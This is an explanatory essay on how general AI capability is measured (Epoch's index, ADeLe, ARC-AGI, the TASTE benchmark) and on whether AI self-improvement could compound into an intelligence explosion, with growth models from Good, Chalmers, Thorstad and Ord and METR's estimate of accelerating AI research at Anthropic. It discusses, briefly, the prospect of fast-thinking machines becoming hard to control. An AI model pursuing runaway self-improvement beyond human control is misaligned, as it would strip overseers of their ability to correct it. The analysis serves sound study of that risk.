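Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The group warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index is as good at mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 on the general index.

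A separate Epoch AI analysis compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If a model's abilities in different fields were unrelated, the second figure would be close to zero. Both figures are somewhat inflated because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

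### One ability, or one budget?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variance left in the index's data after the general dimension, which accounts for about half of the total. Models score highly on the next dimension, which is only borderline statistically significant, if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

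The article offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The two explanations resemble the opposing sides in Spearman's dispute with Thomson, except that in the contingent world the common cause is the developer's budget.

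"Claudiness" slightly favours the view that models do well across many tasks because developers train them for each one. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The large sums that developers spend on training material for particular industries also support this view. The early history of language models is evidence against it, since training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a cleaner test, but outsiders do not know what that data contains.

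### Predicting success on new questions

If something carries over between tasks, we should be able to predict how a model will do on a task it has never tried. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, using 18 scales instead of one. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains.

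The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on how much of each ability they demand, from 0 to 5 or more. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. They then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's score for each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a loading or a factor score, this number does not depend on which other models are in the study.

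The profiles explain results that seem contradictory. The table shows the accuracy of one mid-sized model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on four benchmarks that are all meant to test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Main demands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Little reasoning, little knowledge | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Substantial mathematical reasoning | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning, much scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
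| OlymMATH Hard | Very demanding mathematical reasoning | 13.3% |

The first and last rows reflect the same level of ability, but someone who saw only the first could say that the model reasons well, and someone who saw only the last could say that it cannot reason.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict individual answers from the ratings and each model's past results. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored about 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks it had not seen and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but fell further behind the program as the tasks became less familiar.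 Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but the closest number in the paper is for GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

These results show that abilities carry over to new tasks but are at least partly separate. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step raised their scores for logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, for understanding what other people think and want. The improvement spread beyond the training's apparent target, but not to every ability.

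The ratings also show the kind of overlap Thomson had in mind. None of the 20 benchmarks measured only what its designers intended. One test of medical calculation depended heavily on finding the relevant details in a long text. Two benchmarks that require careful reading will correlate even if one is about medicine and the other about law.

### Chollet's ratio

All these methods measure what a model can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it with enough training data. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in the words that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. Leaving out some weights, the formula is

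intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system met in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 1.8, so they score 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. The first is four times as intelligent by this measure, although both do the task equally well.

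The noughts-and-crosses program scores 0 because its designers covered every situation it meets. A quick learner who has not yet learned anything can have a high score and very little capability. The formula therefore measures something that general capability leaves out, but it cannot replace general capability. The formula is also impossible to calculate exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

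Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, and leading models at first scored a few per cent. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it.

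ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. It counts how many actions a player needs, so it comes closer to measuring efficiency. People could complete all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1% at launch. Launch scores go out of date quickly, as happened with ARC-AGI-2.

A high score on these puzzles shows only that the numerator of Chollet's fraction is large. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles, and developers can generate millions of similar ones. Training on either kind adds to the experience in the denominator. Since companies keep their training data secret, outsiders cannot calculate the ratio. The rapid gains on each version show that models can acquire this skill, but not that they acquire it as efficiently as people do.

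### Strong and weak in unfamiliar places

In 2025, models that could answer graduate-level chemistry questions failed at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people without special training could solve. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this mix of strengths and weaknesses, which differs from a person's. Jaggedness is compatible with a strong general factor. If every model is weak at the same task, the weakness lowers all their scores on it together without changing the correlations between tasks, as would happen if everyone's arithmetic score fell by 20 points.

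By late 2026, one of the clearest examples was judging research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts on which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

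With so few pairs, someone who tossed a coin for each one would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The original 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the rerun is weak evidence that newer models are worse. The gap between the models and the human estimate is much too large to be explained by luck. A score below chance could also be luck, or the model could be consistently picking proposals with some feature that experts dislike.

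Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts in TasteVal, which also concerns AI research, but there it usually had a quick and reliable score to work towards, and TASTE has no such score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers can be checked, and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

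### Will the gap close?

The gap may reflect how developers train models. A program can check a formal proof or run code at almost no cost, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct answers. They can't do this for research proposals or political advice. If this is the whole explanation, the gap should narrow once developers find a usable signal, such as experts' ratings or tests of a model's judgement against the results of past research. Models also did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. The improvement in social understanding found by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that training on checkable problems can help with other kinds.

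People who expect the gap to last accept the same fact about training but doubt that the signal will ever be easy to get. Experienced researchers disagree about proposals, so a single rating is unreliable and developers would have to pay for several per proposal. Waiting to see which proposals succeed could take years, and by then the field may have moved on to other questions. The rerun of *TASTE* is evidence against relying on progress elsewhere to fill the gap, since the newer models had improved a great deal at mathematics and programming but were not noticeably better at judging research.

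The explanation from training is better supported, but it does not justify confidence that the gap will close soon. No theorem shows that machines can learn verifiable tasks but not open-ended ones. People learn to judge research from a few dozen projects and their colleagues' comments, which is very little feedback by the standards of AI training. Whether models can do the same depends on their efficiency in Chollet's sense, which benchmark scores do not measure. If models still need far more feedback than people for each new skill, they will stay weakest in fields where feedback is slow and scarce, even if their average score rises.

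## Under what conditions could gains in intelligence compound?

AI models already help researchers write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. If each model is better at this work than the last, one improvement could speed up the next. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by this kind of feedback.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's repair

The term comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument runs roughly as follows:

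1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore, there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. If people designed the first such machine, a better designer could improve on it. But the argument doesn't establish how large later improvements will be. Suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third 5% more intelligent than the second, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

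The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

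Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming a single general ability. He assumes only that some specific skill, such as programming, improves the ability to build systems with more of that skill. Other abilities then improve only as far as they correlate with it, so an explosion in programming ability might bring better science but not better political judgement.

The evidence for proportionality is thin. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies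 are sound, so the proportionality thesis remains a hypothesis that would have to be tested by measurement. Chalmers admits that the thesis might be false, but thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the more likely reason is that people or machines chose not to build the next system.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such claims are extraordinary and need equally strong evidence, then gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

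One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder regardless of who works on them.

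This is probably true, but it doesn't settle how fast progress will be. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout those decades, because companies increased their research effort fast enough to offset the harder problems. In an intelligence explosion, the extra effort would come from the AI systems. The outcome depends on whether their research output grows faster than the difficulty.

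Bottlenecks could also limit compounding. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that even one component that is hard to speed up would delay self-improvement. The arithmetic is correct, but AI research at ten times its usual pace would still make a decade of progress every year.

Thorstad's remaining reasons are physical limits and weak returns to computing power. Transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely creates heat that is hard to remove. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent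 between 1972 and 2022, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, respond partly by defending a weaker hypothesis. They argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, and that the objections to it are much less convincing. This concedes something to Thorstad, whose case is strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. A brief period of rapid progress could end before the same obstacles became severe.

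### Can a mind improve apart from its surroundings?

François Chollet objected on different grounds in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always part of a broader system, so improving a "brain in jar" cannot raise it indefinitely. A human brain is specialised in the problem of being human and might not survive a few days in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence.

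Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks problem-solving is independent of its environment. But he argues that some minds work in far more environments than others, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. People could probably also learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. Human infants have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that develop without company. The example of isolated children therefore doesn't show that such brains are impossible.

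Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go. People learn it from stronger players and from centuries of recorded games, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo also started from recorded games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no recorded games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. This is a small case of compounding, because each improvement also gave the program a stronger opponent to learn from.

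AlphaGo Zero is a good counterexample to the claim that expertise has to come from a culture. But a computer can simulate Go exactly and determine the winner of every game, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. An AI that designs chips or medicines has to wait for results from a factory or a laboratory. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore supports a limit on how fast a mind can improve, but doesn't prove that improvement is impossible.

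### A model of compounding

The usual way to make these disagreements precise is the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The returns parameter, r, determines how that rate depends on the current level. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth. The table uses k = 1 and a starting level of 1.

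| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | – |

When r is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵, which keeps rising but never becomes infinite. When r is 1.2, it is A = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)⁵. The denominator reaches zero at time 5, so A grows to infinity as t approaches 5, which mathematicians call a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, show that in general, growth at least this steep must reach infinity in finite time whenever the exponent is above 1. If the exponent is at most 1 and k stays bounded, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time.

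With r = 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 13% less time than the one before, and with r = 0.8 it takes 15% more. Yet even with r = 0.8, each additional unit of capability takes less time than the last. In that case, whether "each gain makes the next easier" depends on whether one counts units or doublings.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The value of r depends on how research responds to more researchers and to past success. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

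dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

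Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier growth model with

r = 1 + λ − β

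Growth reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. This happens with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, where r is 1.2. It does not happen if ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, with β = 0.9, where r is 0.8. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence that they do cannot by itself rule out an explosion. It would have to show that the effect outweighs the growing workforce.

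The value of λ for AI researchers is disputed too. In an online discussion of the paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. A critic answered that the copies would all share that engineer's blind spots. This worry grows with the number of copies, since a second copy of an excellent engineer is very useful but the millionth may mostly repeat work that others have done.

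Ord points out that this model describes growth in efficiency and the supply of labour, not in intelligence, because running more copies gives a larger workforce of equally capable researchers. Ord treats this as a kind of lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. That is reasonable if the systems can already do every part of the research. If they judge research ideas as badly as recent models did on the TASTE benchmark, more copies might mainly produce more ideas, with nobody able to tell which are good.

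### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the model with a fixed r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of choosing that particular equation. If dA/dt is some other function f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

since 1/f(A) is the time that each small gain takes at level A. There is a singularity only if this total is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is 1. For f(A) = A × log A, it is infinite, although growth is much faster than exponential. Starting from 2.7, the level is about 15 at time 1, 1,600 at time 2 and 500 million at time 3, but it is always finite.

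Research could follow this second pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of A, because they learn from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, considered this form more plausible than growth that reaches infinity. But Ord describes the range of functions that produce this pattern as narrow, and growth could easily fall outside that range if researchers duplicated effort or new ideas became harder to find.

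The range is much wider when the model includes the time that feedback takes. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound must cross the room before the microphone picks it up. Improvements in AI also come in steps, some of which take months or years.

Suppose each round of improvement takes one year and adds A² to the current level, A. From a starting level of 1, the yearly levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity at the end of the first year. The stepwise version never does, because a finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount. Rounds of fixed length therefore normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

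### Generation time

To reach infinity, the rounds themselves must get shorter. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one round, from a system to its improved successor, and proves that capability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to an infinite total, so that capability eventually passes every level.

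A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. If round n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A, the level rises extremely fast, but there is no singularity because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to the level, the generation times add up to about 100.6 years while the gains have no finite total, so the level reaches infinity after about 100.6 years. Yet for a century the second system would be far behind the first. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to which process would transform the world sooner.

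In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, whose prior AIXI uses, gave the classic example of shrinking generation times. Suppose that computing speeds double after two years of research, and that AI systems running on these computers do the research. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, by which time speed is infinite.

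Real research cannot become infinitely fast, because somebody has to build and test the new machines. If no doubling can take less than 0.1 years, the first five still take 3.875 years in total, but every later one takes 0.1 years. Research speed then doubles ten times a year but stays finite.

| Years from the start | No minimum generation time | Minimum of 0.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times the original speed | 4 times |
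| 4 | infinite | 64 times |
| 5 | – | 65,536 times |

The minimum removes the asymptote but leaves growth of about a thousandfold a year. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. Some forms of feedback, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, can take decades. Improving the main training process takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but Ord expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

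In a scenario Ord finds plausible, AI first progresses exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as machines take over the research and the time between generations falls. Once that time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as improvements run out. The growth model with r above 1 might fit the second phase well and fail completely afterwards.

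Measurements from one phase are therefore weak evidence about the next. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be about 310 times its original level after a year and would remain finite in every later month, although many people would expect a singularity from the first three months. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

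### What scale should A use?

All these results depend on treating capability as a number, but researchers have no agreed scale for it. On the Elo scale used in chess, for example, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, and neither scale is more correct.

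This weakens Thorstad's argument from chess, because the linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. But it doesn't show that intelligence would explode. Compounding depends on how much faster a system can improve AI, and a program that doubles its odds at chess doesn't design chips twice as fast. Anyone who uses odds to argue for an explosion still has to show that they track the ability to do research.

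The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If a capability score grows with r = 1.2, its square grows with r = 1.1. Both reach infinity at the same time, and Ord shows that taking a logarithm does not remove a singularity either. But an estimate of r means little without a stated scale.

On some scales, a score can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, and that share rises by two percentage points a year.

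| Year | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows the growth model exactly, with r = 2, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks. Ord warns of a similar weakness in a popular measure of AI progress, the evaluation group METR's estimate of how long a task an AI model can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. This figure could in principle become infinite while the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn efficiently.

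Hutter (2012) shows in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that whether progress in chess appears bounded depends on the scale used to measure it. If perfect play scores 1, a program's score I can only approach that limit. If the score is instead measured as 1 / (1 − I), it grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter considers the first scale more plausible because going from nearly perfect to perfect play is only a slight improvement.

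### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

In Solomonoff's example, speed doubles. Hutter argues that faster thinking is not the same as greater intelligence, and imagines a computer simulation inhabited by intelligent programs. If a better computer runs the whole simulation twice as fast, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems slower. They make the same decisions, but outside observers see them decide sooner.

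If the inhabitants speed up but their surroundings do not, they can think longer about each observation. Their decisions should improve, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought. After ten doublings, Solomonoff's researchers could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, but an experiment that needs a year of real time would still take a year.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a sharper form of the objection, which is that faster computers need not become more intelligent than people, just as a dog will never beat a decent human chess player however fast it thinks. In reply, the review cites Bostrom's argument that a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would be very hard to control, even if its thoughts were no deeper. It also cites the researcher Kaj Sotala, who expects machines to develop better ways of representing problems, which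 would improve the quality of their thinking as well as its speed.

The dog fails because its brain cannot use extra time to play better chess. Many AI methods can improve with more time, including search programs that use it to examine more moves. As in the mail sorter example, a faster machine running the same program can also do better when it has a deadline. But Hutter notes that other methods stop improving long before they reach the best possible answer. Speed therefore contributes to an intelligence explosion only if the systems run programs that make good use of it, or use the extra time to invent such programs.

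Chalmers shows how gains in speed and intelligence could work together. In his example, each generation takes two years of its designers' own thinking time to build, and is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. Within four calendar years, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. Without the increase in speed, each 10% gain in intelligence would take two years, and a hundredfold increase would take almost a century.

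### Where growth would stop

Universal intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, has a maximum, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. The maximum rules out unlimited growth in the score, but not a very large rise from the human level. Hutter writes that, taken at face value, the maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but he knows of no good reason to think that people are near it. He adds that a tiny advantage in the score might decide a contest between two very capable agents.

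Physics sets other limits. Hans Bremermann derived one in the 1960s from Einstein's formula relating mass to energy and from Planck's constant, which links energy to frequency.

| Limit | What it restricts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | Energy needed to erase one bit of information | At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | Speed of computation for each kilogram of matter | At most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second |
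| Speed of light | How far a signal can travel | 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second |

By Landauer's limit, a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Computers can avoid some of this energy use with reversible operations, which erase nothing. Jafari and colleagues use limits on power, memory and communication to work out when a particular facility could not support runaway growth, however good its software.

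The speed of light limits the size of a mind and the growth of its resources. A signal needs at least 43 milliseconds to cross the diameter of the Earth, so a computer that large would be slow to combine results from its distant parts. If a civilisation expanded into space at almost the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow with the cube of time. Doubling the time would multiply its resources by about eight, which is far slower than exponential growth in the long run.

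These limits are far above what present machines and brains achieve. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 34 powers of ten below Bremermann's limit for a kilogram of matter. But a quantity that doubled ten times a year, as in the example with a minimum generation time, would grow by 34 powers of ten in about 11 years.

Growth would probably stop much earlier. Ord lists several lower ceilings:

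- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same computer.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The available training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially skills that people cannot put into words.
- The first system to improve itself may have flaws that prevent it from getting very far.

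A system could also reach a design that every small change makes worse, even though a much better, very different design exists. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress for long, because there are so many ways to change a mind and because a designer can jump straight to a distant design instead of moving towards it in small steps. A good designer can sometimes do this, but it has to know which distant design to choose.

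Population growth shows the risk of extending a curve too far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted past growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The fit was good, and world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth then slowed because people began to have fewer children, not because the population had reached the best possible size. In 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion.

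An intelligence explosion could likewise end for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or data. Ord concludes that explosions need not all end at the same level of intelligence. One that began with a better learning method or more varied data might continue long after another had stopped.

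## Are gains in AI research compounding now?

Outsiders can seldom test the growth models on real data, because AI companies rarely reveal how fast their unreleased models are improving or how much of the research those models do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

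### METR's estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

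| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The result is lower when other developers' models are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

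In spring 2026, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether the apparent acceleration was a single data point produced by an unsustainable increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

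Readers cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

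Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more benchmarks, which leaves fewer questions that can distinguish a good model from a better one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models. The evidence for faster progress on these tests is fairly good, but METR calls the link to broader abilities uncertain.

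### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. The reasons for this guess are redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double its pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Growth rates from Genewein and colleagues help illustrate the argument. They estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, which together multiply effective computing power by about 12 a year. Progress at twice that pace would multiply it by 12 × 12 = 144. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 36,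 which means improving about 3.3 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster without more experiments requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, and notes that staff informally report a factor of about 12.

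The agreement between these two numbers is weaker support than it looks. In an early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but called its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A later review by METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

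Extra computing power could explain part of the acceleration as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

For algorithms to improve three times as fast, labour would have to rise 7.4-fold if compute for experiments stayed the same, or 4.2-fold if it doubled. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because a company can expand its experiments without using more compute to train its final models.

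AI has a large effect in both calculations. They differ on how well the process could sustain itself, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, while extra chips have to be manufactured.

### Why code is not research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A securities filing in October reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

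Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, and they may rate models of the same design too generously. The share also depends partly on how "leading" a piece of work is defined. Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. AI may also speed up the other 74%, but the figure does not measure that.

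Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months cannot continue at the same growth rate for another six, and the last tasks left may be the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI cannot yet design its successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

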